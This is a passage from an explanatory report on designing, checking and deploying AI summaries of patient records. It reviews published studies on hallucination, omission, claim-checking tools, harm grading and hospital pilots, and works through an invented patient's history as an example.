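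| Care team | Cardiologist; rhythm specialist; primary care doctor |
| Course and plan | Recent triggers; whether the disease is getting worse; the patient's wishes about treatment |

The program first selected the latest discharge summary, admission note, clinic note and heart ultrasound report. GPT-4o searched each note for each item, which gave up to 80 answers, many of them blank. The program grouped the answers by item and labelled each with the type and date of its note. GPT-4o then wrote the summary from these answers, pointed out conflicts and listed the source notes at the end.

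Eight physicians tested the summaries. Each answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, using the record alone for half of the patients and the record plus the summary for the other half. They took an average of 9.45 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.30 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). Accuracy was 86.7% with the summary and 88.1% without. Practice had a larger effect on time than the summary, with the average falling from 12.50 minutes for a physician's first patient to 8.57 for the last.

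Physicians who relied on the summary for more questions finished faster. This is weak evidence that the summary saved time, because they chose when to use it and may have used it most for patients with simple histories. They answered 83% of the questions about past heart procedures from the summary alone, but only 28% of those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. Verma and colleagues suggest that a physician can easily accept a fact in the summary, but can't tell whether a fact the summary omits is also missing from the record.

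All eight said they would likely use such summaries, and seven expected to save time. But some lost confidence after finding errors. One said the facts in a summary were "completely wrong", and another stopped relying on a summary that gave "NA" for the type of heart failure.

The design can only find information that the list covers and that appears in the notes the program selects. One physician said that other problems, such as bleeding, may matter more in practice than the heart history. The summary could miss such a problem in Mrs A's record, because a heart failure list has no direct question about bleeding from the gut and the latest notes may not mention what happened in 2021. A patient with several diseases needs several lists, with the shared questions merged. Verma and colleagues propose a library of common items for this purpose.

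*Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) reports that earlier systems, which selected whole sentences and then rewrote them, handled long inputs well but often selected the wrong sentences and produced less coherent text.

### Drafting first and revising afterwards

MedAgentBrief, a system that Stanford researchers built to write discharge summaries, starts with a draft and improves it. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, describe three steps:

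1. The model writes a first draft from the admission note and the final progress note.
2. It reads the remaining progress notes one at a time, from earliest to latest. After each note it adds any important information to the draft, with a tag that identifies the note.
3. It reviews the finished text for claims without support and corrects them. The program then turns the tags into links to the notes.

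The first draft already contains the beginning and end of the stay, so the later steps mainly fill in the middle. But the model reads the older notes after the final one, so unless each note is clearly dated, it could replace a later decision with an earlier, outdated plan.

Grolleau and colleagues compared MedAgentBrief with a single prompt on 30 Stanford patients who had stayed in hospital for 2 to 14 days. For each patient, senior doctors picked the three facts they considered most important from the physician-written discharge summary, and a panel of ten models voted on whether the AI-written summary included each one. GPT-4o included 48% of these facts with a single prompt and 65% with MedAgentBrief. Every other model they tested also improved.

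The AI text contradicted between 10% and 25% of the key facts, depending on the model and method. One patient had switched from fondaparinux, an injected anticoagulant, to apixaban, but the summary mentioned only that the patient started apixaban. The next doctor would not have known that the patient had already taken another drug for the same purpose, and would have had no reason to ask why it was changed. A summary could omit Mrs A's change from warfarin in the same way.

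*AgenticSum* (2026), another system that drafts, checks and revises, also scored best when it corrected the text after drafting. In August 2025, Stanford began using MedAgentBrief on a 24-bed unit, where physicians received its drafts by email each morning. That version ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, so the GPT-4o figures do not describe its accuracy.

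### What each design costs

The estimates below apply each design to all 400 of Mrs A's notes, at 600 tokens each. They assume that the list of questions and the draft each take 500 tokens.

| Design | Model calls | Input tokens | Order of the calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 1 | 240,000 | Single call |
| Extract, then write | 401 | About 440,000, plus the extracted facts | All notes at once, then the summary |
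| Draft, then revise | 400 | About 440,000 | One after another |

Revision takes much longer than extraction because each call has to wait for the previous one. At five seconds per call, Mrs A's summary would take 33 minutes. The model would also write out the 500-token draft about 400 times, and providers usually charge several times more for output than for input. For a stay with 12 progress notes, the median in the Stanford test, revision needs about 13 calls and can run overnight.

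Extracted facts can be stored and reused. When Mrs A's next note arrives, the program has to read only that note before writing a new summary, and it can use the same facts to write one summary for the GP and another for the kidney specialist. This makes extraction the better choice for a long history, provided the questions cover what the readers need. Revision suits a single hospital stay, and one prompt suits a record that fits comfortably in the context window. These recommendations are based on cost and on how the designs work, because the accuracy figures come from different patients and tests and can't be compared directly.

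### Links from sentences to their sources

The physicians in the heart failure study liked having references but disliked scrolling to the end of the summary to read them. They asked to see the source by pointing at a footnote, and to know who had written it.

Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested a more direct kind of link. When a clinician clicks on a sentence in the summary, the original note opens beside it with the matching sentence highlighted. A small model turns every sentence into an embedding, and the program finds the sentence in the source note with the highest cosine similarity to each summary sentence. It labels a match of 0.70 or more "verified". The team chose that threshold by looking at examples, without formal validation.

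A false sentence can still get this label. For example, "She takes warfarin" would probably pass as a match for "She no longer takes warfarin" because the two share most of their words. It is safer to keep the source of each fact attached from the extraction step onward, so that the program doesn't have to infer a sentence's source afterwards.

The study ran from November 2023 to January 2024 with 46 clinicians, including medical students, and used two invented patient charts. Participants gave the interface an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. They clicked on statements that were important, unexpected or likely to affect a decision, rather than checking every sentence, and said that seeing the exact line made the summary easier to trust.

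Parambath and colleagues did not measure trust with and without the links, so these comments are the only evidence that trust changed. They also did not measure whether clinicians found errors or checked facts faster. One of the three researchers is affiliated with Abstractive Health, a company that makes summary software.

Doctors who check only some of a summary's statements may miss errors that look ordinary, a weakness the study could not reveal. In the faulty summary of Mrs A, a doctor might well click on "lung cancer" but not on "Creatinine today 1.6". Even clicking on "lung cancer" might mislead the doctor, because the link would open a resident's note containing those words. Links should therefore also show the note's date and author.

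### A summary for Mrs A's admission

The reader is the doctor who admits Mrs A on 30 November 2026. These questions set the contents of the summary:

| Question | Why the doctor needs the answer |
|---|---|
| Why has she come today? | It determines which parts of her history are relevant |
| Which long-term conditions could make her breathless? | Atrial fibrillation can |
| Which anticoagulant does she take, and since when? | Adding a second one could make her bleed |
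| Has a drug harmed her before? | She bled on warfarin, and apixaban also carries a risk of bleeding |
| How do her kidneys compare with earlier years? | Kidney function affects drug doses |
| Have tests disproved any diagnosis in her notes? | Three notes still contain "lung cancer" |
| Which records does the summary cover? | Treatment at another hospital may be missing |

A real list would also ask about allergies and the latest heart ultrasound, neither of which appears in the invented record.

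The extraction step finds the 2023 scan, the benign biopsy of 9 May 2023 and the three later notes that list "lung cancer". If the program always used the newest entry, it would report cancer, because the copied notes came after the biopsy. That rule works for her prescriptions, where a newer entry usually replaces an older one, but for a diagnosis the program has to compare the evidence behind each statement.

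The three copied notes aren't based on a test, whereas the biopsy examined the tissue itself. But a biopsy can miss a tumour, so the program should also search all records after 9 May 2023 for a new scan, a second biopsy or cancer treatment. It finds none, so the summary reports the benign result. If it had found one, the summary should have included both the benign result and the later record so that the doctor could decide.

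Read from top to bottom, the left column is the finished summary, in 76 words. The right column shows what each link opens.

| Summary | Source in the record |
|---|---|
| 74-year-old woman, breathless today, 30 November 2026. | Emergency department entry, 2026-11-30 |
| Atrial fibrillation since March 2019. | Clinic diagnosis, 2019-03-12 |
| Takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily, started February 2022. | Prescription, 2022-02-15 |
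| Bled from the gut on warfarin in June 2021; warfarin stopped the next day. | Hospital diagnosis, 2021-06-03; prescriptions, 2019-03-12 and 2021-06-04 |
| Creatinine 1.9 mg/dL today, up from 1.6 in June 2025 and 1.0 in April 2023. | Laboratory results, 2026-11-30, 2025-06-10 and 2023-04-20 |
| Lung biopsy benign, May 2023; three later notes list "lung cancer" without new evidence. | Pathology report, 2023-05-09; resident's note, 2023-09-14, and two copies |
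| Based on this hospital's records from March 2019 to 30 November 2026. | List of records searched |

The summary mentions the disproved cancer because the doctor may otherwise come across one of the copied notes and believe it. Several sentences combine two or more entries, so each needs more than the single link that Parambath and colleagues' interface provides. The words "without new evidence" have no entry to link to because they refer to a search that found nothing. Their link should open the list of notes, scans and pathology reports that the program searched after the biopsy.

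## Checking a summary against the record

The links in Mrs A's summary let her doctor check one sentence at a time. A hospital deciding whether to use the tool needs to know how often the summaries are wrong and how much harm the errors could do. Staff have to agree on what counts as an error, then check enough summaries to trust the result.

### What to count

A claim is a single statement that is either true or false, such as "She takes apixaban". An unsupported claim is either a fabrication, which means the record contains nothing on the subject, or an inaccuracy, which means the record contradicts it. An omission is a fact the reader needs that is missing from the summary.

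| Error | Example for Mrs A |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | "Lives with her daughter", when no entry mentions her home |
| Inaccuracy | "Takes warfarin", when the prescription ended in 2021 |
| Omission | No mention that she bled from the gut in 2021 |

Two percentages follow from these definitions:

support = supported claims / all claims in the summary

coverage = required facts in the summary / all required facts

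Support and coverage are each easy to maximise alone. A summary with one correct sentence has 100% support, and a copy of the whole record has 100% coverage. Neither percentage measures harm, so a reviewer also has to judge what could happen to the patient if nobody corrects an error.

Published error rates often use different units. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies that found hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), which found 191 faulty sentences among the 12,999 in 450 notes. These errors could have affected up to 42% of the notes.

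### Why matching words is not enough

Many researchers score a summary by how closely its wording matches one that a doctor wrote. ROUGE-L, the score that Kruse and colleagues used, rewards words that appear in the same order in both texts. Suppose the doctor wrote "Doctors stopped warfarin in June 2021":

| Model's sentence | Correct? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "Doctors continued warfarin in June 2021" | No | 83 |
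| "She no longer takes warfarin" | Yes | 18 |

The false sentence shares five of its six words with the doctor's sentence, while the true one shares only "warfarin". BERTScore, which compares embeddings instead of exact words, handles paraphrases better. But "stopped" and "continued" appear in similar sentences, so BERTScore may also give the false sentence a high score.

The doctor's text may also contain mistakes, which a model would repeat if it copied the text perfectly. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered, and the notes averaged 10.7 differences in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

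### A rating form for clinicians

PDSQI-9 is a form clinicians use to rate AI summaries of several notes. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, adapted it from an older form for rating doctors' notes. Raters judge whether the summary is accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible and succinct, and whether it cites its sources, draws the information together and avoids stigmatising language. They score some items on a five-point scale and answer others yes or no.

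Three senior physicians trained the raters with three scored examples, and the raters practised on three more cases. Seven physicians then made 779 ratings of 200 summaries. Their reliability was 0.867, where 1 means perfect consistency.

That figure makes the form look more reliable than it is, for two reasons. It is the reliability of several raters' average score, and if five raters were averaged, the reliability of a single rater would be only about 0.57. The researchers had also told the models to put mistakes in many of the summaries, and raters agree more easily when some summaries are plainly bad.

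A rating took about 10 or 11 minutes, including reading the notes, which had a median length of about 3,000 words. Mrs A's notes have about 47 times as many tokens as the median patient's. Longer notes led to lower thoroughness scores and more disagreement between raters about them, so a hospital that tests only short records will probably get results that are too good.

Reviewers can use the form to catch a summary that is muddled or useless even though every statement in it is true. But an accuracy score of 3 out of 5 doesn't show which sentence is false.

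### Testing one claim at a time

VeriFact, a system built at Stanford, checks each statement separately. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe these steps:

1. A model rewrites the summary as single claims.
2. It does the same with every note in the patient's record and stores the results as facts, each with its date, type of note and type of author.
3. For each claim, a search by meaning and keywords finds the most relevant facts. A second model puts them in order, and the best versions of the system kept 50.
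4. A model acting as judge compares the claim with those facts and labels it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed", with a reason.
5. The program counts the labels and lists the reasons on a score sheet.

"Not Supported" means the record contradicts the claim or supports only part of it. "Not Addressed" means the record does not mention the claim.

In one example, the system split a summary of a man with an infected bile duct into 30 claims and marked 27 as supported. The summary gave septic shock as the reason he needed a breathing tube, but according to the nurses' notes, doctors had inserted it for a procedure. The summary also mentioned heart muscle disease and vomiting, but the judge found no record of either.

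Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements from the hospital summaries of 100 patients in MIMIC-III. Clinicians wrote some of the summaries, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the others. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became the reference answer. Additional physicians chose the label when all three differed. The first round of labelling took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per label.

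These are the results for the summaries that the model wrote:

| Unit | VeriFact's agreement with the final labels | Clinicians' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

The paper's abstract compares VeriFact's 92.7% agreement with 88.5%, the highest agreement between clinicians, but those figures come from different rows of the results table. On single claims, VeriFact's agreement rate matched the clinicians'. Even this comparison favours VeriFact, because agreeing with a majority of clinicians is easier than agreeing with one other clinician. HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) covers the version published in *NEJM AI*, where VeriFact's highest agreement rose to 93.2%.

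Most claims in these summaries were true, so overall agreement is a poor measure of how well a checker finds false ones. The clinicians agreed on only 34% of the single claims that at least one of them had marked "Not Supported". A hospital should therefore also ask what share of false claims the checker catches and what share of its warnings are correct.

*CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that grades the evidence for each sentence from strong support to direct contradiction. On 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, the system caught 90.9% of contradictions, and 76.5% of its contradiction warnings were correct. However, a model had planted the errors, for example by changing "aspirin 81 mg" to "aspirin 325 mg", and such changes may be easier to find than natural mistakes.

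Automatic checkers can raise many false alarms. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, reviewed all 606 claims that a checker had rejected. Only 44.7% to 50.6% were real hallucinations, depending on the search method. The checker compared claims with treatment guidelines, not patient records, so the rate may differ for summaries, but a person has to review the rejected claims before anyone reports them as an error rate.

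### Finding what is missing

A claim checker examines only the sentences in a summary, so it cannot detect omissions. Asking a model "Is anything important missing?" does not solve this. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a model judge on pairs of consultation notes, one correct and one with a single error. The table shows how often the judge gave the faulty note the lower score, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 50%.

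| Error in the note | Range across eight judges |
|---|---|
| Added or altered statement | 79–94% |
| Missing fact | 50–63% |

The judges had to answer without reasoning first. A Gemini model whose reasoning could not be switched off showed the same gap, scoring 95–96% on added or altered statements and 55–68% on missing facts.

The researchers got better results when a model listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of correct notes. Putting the same procedure in a single prompt caught 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2%. Most omissions still went undetected, especially when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. The researchers work for a company that sells such checks. A long patient record would also produce a far longer list of facts than one consultation.

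Clinicians can make the list instead, as they did for MedFactEval, which tested Stanford's discharge summaries using three key facts per patient. Grolleau and colleagues checked the votes of its ten-model panel by having seven physicians judge the same facts and taking the physicians' majority vote as the correct answer.

They measured agreement with kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

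kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The panel of models scored 0.81, and a single physician averaged 0.67 when compared with the other six. About 65% of the facts were present in these summaries by GPT-4o, and at that rate the scores correspond to roughly 91% and 85% raw agreement. With only 30 patients, the margin of error was wide, so the result shows that the panel was about as good as one physician, but not that it was better. On summaries by DeepSeek-R1, the panel's lead shrank to 0.02.

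Three facts cover little of a long patient history. The doctors also chose them from a colleague's discharge summary, so the list could not include anything the colleague forgot. For Mrs A, the questions used to decide what her admission summary should contain would make a better list, because a doctor wrote them before seeing any summary.

Doctors' past summaries can also show what they consider important. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a small model on 3,500 hospital admissions to predict which sentences from the notes doctors would include in their summary of the stay. For a new patient, the small model picks the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers them. Screening one summary cost between $0.03 and $0.13.

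Two clinicians reviewed the program's ten strongest warnings about omissions in each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, while both confirmed only 2.8, which shows how much doctors differ about what a summary needs. The study did not measure how many omissions the program missed. The program learned from doctors' habits, so it is also likely to overlook facts that doctors often leave out.

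### Grading the harm

Asgari and colleagues graded errors in notes that GPT-4 wrote from 25 mock primary care consultations. Two doctors checked each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Errors counted as major if, left uncorrected, they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| Error | Total | Major | Share that were major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences in the notes | 191 | 84 | 44% |
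| Omitted sentences from the transcripts | 1,712 | 286 | 16.7% |

Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major errors, but omissions were so common that they accounted for more than three times as many major errors. Checking only for false statements would therefore have missed most of the major errors.

The team then estimated the risk of each major error from how likely it is to occur and how badly it could hurt someone. Errors that occur in under 1% of notes count as very unlikely, and those in over 90% as very likely. The scale of harm runs from brief upset or minor injury to the death of several patients. A rare error that could kill a patient may therefore need more attention than a common one that would only annoy the reader.

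*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that individual errors in summaries of 100 visits had a low potential for harm on average, but a low average does not rule out a few dangerous errors.

Both human and model graders need written rules. In the work by Fox and colleagues, two models graded the importance of the same details without a rubric, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.18). With a rubric, kappa rose to 0.66, although part of the gain may come from using a different pair of models and different details.

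Grading also helps a team compare versions of a tool. Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before it wrote the note. This method produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions across 25 consultations, compared with 4 and 24 when a structured prompt was used on the same consultations. The result is a reason for caution about extracting facts first, though the model dates from 2023 and the consultations were short enough to fit in one prompt. All the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that develops AI tools for clinical notes.

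### Errors that pass the check

VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, so its judge may well label Mrs A's copied "lung cancer" as "Supported". Chung and colleagues acknowledge that old errors can remain in the record and mislead the system. A checker therefore needs the same merged copies and status lines as the model that writes the summary.

Old facts cause a similar problem. A judge that ignores dates may accept "She takes warfarin" because of a prescription from 2019. VeriFact's judge did no better when the facts were listed in chronological order than by relevance, which suggests that it made little use of the dates. For drugs and test results, ordinary software can compare the claim with the current entry in the structured record.

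A true claim can also fail the check if it isn't in the record, as when a doctor adds something the patient said that morning before anyone has entered it. The clinicians' own summaries in the VeriFact test had this problem because they drew on conversations and notes missing from MIMIC-III. Agreement on single claims was only 79.2% for these summaries, even after the researchers merged the two negative labels.

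The judge model may also repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote the summary. Chung and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to write the summaries, split them into claims and judge the claims. If a model misreads an abbreviation when it writes, it may misread it again when it checks. A model from another company is a safer judge, but it may have learned from much of the same text.

A panel of judges improves on a single judge only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong on about 20% of claims. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of claims. If they all misread the same claims, the majority is still wrong on 20%. Clinicians should therefore check some of the claims that the judges accepted, as well as those they rejected.

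### Scoring a summary of Mrs A's history

Suppose a tool writes a longer summary for Mrs A's GP. The summary makes 40 claims, and the record supports 37 of them. Her doctors had listed 20 facts that the GP needs, and the summary contains 15 of them.

support = 37 / 40 = 92.5%

coverage = 15 / 20 = 75%

The three unsupported claims are very different:

| Claim | What the record shows | Possible harm |
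|---|---|---|
| "Lives with her daughter" | Nothing about her home | The GP may assume she has help, but can ask her |
| "Creatinine 1.3 in May 2025" | 1.3 is from May 2024 | Slight; the later values still show the decline |
| "Takes warfarin 5 mg daily" | Warfarin stopped in 2021; apixaban since 2022 | The GP prescribes warfarin as well, and she bleeds |

Correcting the first two claims raises support to 97.5% but leaves the summary dangerous. The summary would be much safer with only the warfarin claim corrected, even though its support would then be lower, at 95%.

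The five missing facts need the same scrutiny. If they include apixaban and the 2021 bleed, nothing in the summary would lead the GP to doubt the warfarin. A useful score sheet would therefore list the support, the coverage and every major error, and a single major error would fail the summary.

The support figure also depends on how finely a model splits the text. *FactEHR*, a study of 2,168 clinical notes, found that Llama 3 extracted fewer and less consistent facts than Gemini. Grolleau and colleagues report that the number of facts per sentence differed between models by a factor of up to 2.6. If another model split the correct parts of Mrs A's summary more finely and got 80 claims in total, the same three errors would give 96.3% support. A hospital comparing two tools should therefore use the same model and prompt to split both tools' summaries.

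### How many summaries to check

The most useful rate for a hospital is probably the share of summaries with at least one major error. If p is the expected share and d is the margin of error, both as fractions, the number of randomly chosen summaries needed for a 95% confidence interval is about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

| Expected share with a major error | Margin of error | Summaries needed |
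|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±10 points | 97 |
| 10% | ±5 points | 139 |
| 10% | ±3 points | 385 |
| 2% | ±1 point | 753 |

About 140 summaries are a reasonable start for a tool whose error rate is thought to be near 10%. Checking them at 11 minutes each would take one clinician about 25 hours, and much longer for records like Mrs A's. Croxford and colleagues calculated that each of five raters should complete at least 84 ratings, but that was to measure how well raters agree, not how often the tool makes errors.

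If reviewers find no errors in a small sample of n summaries, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The best version in the tests by Asgari and colleagues had no major omissions in 25 notes, so the true rate could be as high as about 12% of notes. To show that the rate is below 1%, reviewers would need to check about 300 summaries and find no major omissions.

Counting claims instead of summaries makes a sample look larger than it is. Twenty-five summaries with 40 claims each contain 1,000 claims, but errors in one summary often share a cause, such as a missing note. If the correlation between claims in the same summary is 0.05, the 1,000 claims are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 39 × 0.05), or about 339 independent claims. Adding patients therefore improves the estimated error rate more than adding claims per patient. The sample also needs enough long records to estimate their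 error rate separately.

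## How summaries have performed in hospitals

Hospitals have published few checks as thorough as the one Mrs A's GP summary needs. They have published comparisons of AI summaries with doctors' own, and reports on pilots in which doctors used the summaries at work. Most of these studies covered a single hospital stay or used models that were old by late 2026, so they are only indirect evidence about a seven-year record like hers.

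### How many hospitals use them

IdemLabs' *Activated Not Audited* (2026) reports that AI summary features had reached about half of US hospitals by the end of 2025, and that Epic's software was producing more than 16 million chart summaries a month. The monthly count almost certainly comes from Epic, because only Epic can see usage across all its customers. IdemLabs has a point of view too, since it argues for independent evaluation of such tools.

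In the American Hospital Association's 2024 technology survey, 80% of hospitals that used AI used models from the company that supplies their record system. Epic's competitors Oracle Health, Meditech and athenahealth also offer summaries. Athenahealth adds its AI features through routine updates at no extra charge, so a clinic may have a summary tool that nobody there chose or tested.

The monthly count includes every summary produced, but doctors may read far fewer. In one New York pilot, for example, a summary appeared whenever a clinician opened a patient's chart before a visit.

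### Blinded comparisons of discharge summaries

Hospitals in San Francisco, Groningen and London have run blinded comparisons of discharge summaries, in which reviewers rated the texts without knowing which ones a model had written. The AI summaries were unedited drafts, but the doctors' were the finished versions from patients' records. The table gives the AI result first.

| | San Francisco | Groningen | London |
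|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 100, from 2019–2022 | 292, from April 2025 | 1,294, from 2022–2023 |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| Reviewers | 22 senior physicians | 8 clinicians | 12 doctors |
| Overall result | Quality 3.67 and 3.77 out of 5 | Total score 14 and 14 out of 15 | 92% and 70% approved with minor edits or none |
| Completeness | AI lower (3.72 and 4.13 out of 5) | AI lower (4.5 and 5.0 out of 5) | AI higher |

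The San Francisco study, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), covered hospital stays of three to six days. NEJM Journal Watch identifies the model as GPT-4. Two physicians reviewed each narrative, and the reviewers liked GPT-4's and the physicians' narratives about equally. GPT-4's contained more omissions and inaccuracies, and averaged 2.91 errors each, compared with 1.82 for the physicians'.

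GPT-4's errors and the physicians' were equally harmful on average, at about 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 7. Six of GPT-4's errors and five of the physicians' could have caused permanent harm or worse. But because GPT-4 made more errors, its narratives as a whole scored 0.84 for potential harm, compared with 0.36 for the physicians'. GPT-4 probably matched the physicians on overall quality because reviewers found its text more concise and easier to follow, so an overall quality score is a poor measure of safety.

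In the Groningen study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, reviewers also judged whether they would trust each summary in routine care. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI summaries. Both rejected nine AI summaries and none of the physicians'. Twenty AI summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, and half of those failed to describe the course of the illness.

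The Groningen reviewers reported no hallucinations, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because the reviewers could not see the patients' records. They could have caught only statements that were implausible or contradicted something else in the text. A reviewer without Mrs A's record would see nothing wrong with "Creatinine today 1.6 mg/dL". The sample may also be unusual, because only 300 of the 1,065 patients who went home that week had a finished letter from a physician.

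The result most favourable to AI comes from Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, in which GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries for half of the stays and the other half kept the clinician's original. All 12 reviewers write discharge summaries at work. An earlier study at the same hospitals, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, developed its prompts on 43 stays and tested them on only nine.

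The reviewers also scored each London summary for the harm that missing or incorrect information could cause. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that 26.2% of the AI summaries and 45.1% of the clinicians' had a worrying score of 3 or higher. For the plan after discharge, the shares were 26.8% and 51.5%. The AI summaries did better partly because the reviewers had a low opinion of the clinicians' summaries. The patients had a median age of 46 and a median stay of three days, so most had much simpler histories than Mrs A.

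Differences in length may explain why the studies disagree about completeness. In Groningen, GPT-4o's summaries averaged 124 words and the physicians' averaged 204, and reviewers found the AI summaries less complete. At NYU Langone in New York, the AI summaries were longer than the physicians', and reviewers found them more complete. A hospital can change the length with one line in the prompt, so a completeness rating partly depends on how the prompt is written.

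### Clinicians working with a tool

Duke University and NYU Langone used real records, under controlled conditions, to test what happens when a doctor uses an AI draft. Comparing the draft with a doctor's finished text does not show this.

Duke's tool, Scout, searches a patient's notes, test results and uploaded documents in response to a typed request, and cites a source for each claim. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, reports a crossover trial, which compares each person's results with the tool to the same person's results without it. Twenty clinicians from seven specialties each completed the same kind of task, such as preparing a case for a tumour board, for ten patients. They used Scout for five patients and only the record system for the other five, and the researchers randomly assigned which came first.

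| Measure | Record system alone | With Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 32.8 | 24.1 |
| Participants' view of their own performance (0–100, lower is better) | 20.1 | 24.9 |

The times included writing the request and waiting for the answer. Senior physicians then graded the finished work without knowing how the participants had produced it. On a ten-point scale, work done with Scout scored 0.84 points higher for completeness. Its accuracy score was 0.20 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

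The Duke trial is better evidence of saved time than the heart failure test by Verma and colleagues, in which physicians were about as fast without a summary. Differences between the tools probably explain much of the gap. Scout answered the participant's own request, whereas the heart failure summary covered a fixed list of items and left some of the physicians' questions unanswered. But Duke's participants knew they were in a trial and had been told to verify their work. A busy clinician might check less, which would save more time but miss more errors.

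*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at NYU Langone using 100 admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. Epic's tool used GPT-3.5 to summarise the notes and GPT-4 to combine the summaries into an account of the stay. Ten residents then improved both the AI draft and the physicians' original account. They had ten minutes to read each record and three minutes to edit each text, and nobody told them which text came from AI.

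The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. These percentages overstate the saving because the AI drafts were longer. The residents changed 617 characters in the AI drafts and 782 in the physicians' texts, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, compared the edited versions and found the AI versions more complete but less accurate. On avoiding made-up or mistaken statements, they judged the physicians' version better in 52 of 200 comparisons, the AI version better in 19, and the two equal in 129. Most of the differences were slight, and the attendings attributed many of them to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. Small and colleagues attribute the ordering errors to the tool's design. The notes didn't fit in GPT-4's context window, so the tool had to summarise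 its own summaries. Newer models don't need that step for a short stay.

### Pilots and early use

Stanford's pilot of MedAgentBrief, the tool that drafts a summary and then revises it note by note, is the best-documented case of doctors using AI discharge summaries in their daily work. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran on one unit from 1 August to 11 October 2025. Eleven hospital physicians received 1,274 drafts covering 384 discharges and used AI text in 57% of the final summaries.

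The physicians overestimated the time they saved. More than 65% thought the tool made them faster, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary, according to TechTarget. The record system's logs showed a drop of about three minutes at most, from 10.7 to 7.8, which could be due to chance. Average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, but only ten physicians answered the survey, and two of them reported more burnout than before. There was also no comparison group, so a quieter period on the unit could explain the fall.

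In November 2024, NYU Langone began piloting Epic's summaries, written by a version of GPT-4, in its outpatient clinics. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* (Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues, 2025) followed 22 clinicians who volunteered to use them. For the 17 with complete data, the average time spent reviewing a chart fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds to 3 minutes 4 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. Six of the 17 took longer than before.

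The clinicians who had reviewed charts most slowly saved the most time. The six who had averaged almost six minutes per chart saved 49 seconds, while the others saved one second. Some of this gain might have happened without the summaries, since people with unusually high times in one period tend to have lower times in the next.

Ten physicians at the University of California, San Diego, tried Epic's chart summary in August and September 2024, before the hospital launched it. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, analysed the physicians' written comments on 147 summaries. The physicians worked in a test system with recent patient records, so their comments are not evidence from live care. The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its own output.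 At 600 tokens per note, that is enough for 13 of Mrs A's 400 notes.

In all three places, users reported missing information more often than false information:

| Place | Summaries with feedback | Missing information | Inaccurate or made-up information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 100 | 25 | 20 inaccurate, 2 made up |
| NYU Langone clinics | 444 | 86 | 13 |
| San Diego | 147 | 46 comments | 5 comments |

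The San Diego tool's small limit explains only some of the omissions. Another 27 comments complained about the limit itself, but several physicians noticed that summaries left out facts from the notes the tool had summarised. One summary, for example, did not mention that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant.

These counts probably understate omissions the most, because missing facts are harder to notice than false ones. Stanford's feedback is also probably too favourable. Physicians gave feedback on 40% of the summaries they used but only 7% of those they did not use, and the unused summaries may have been worse.

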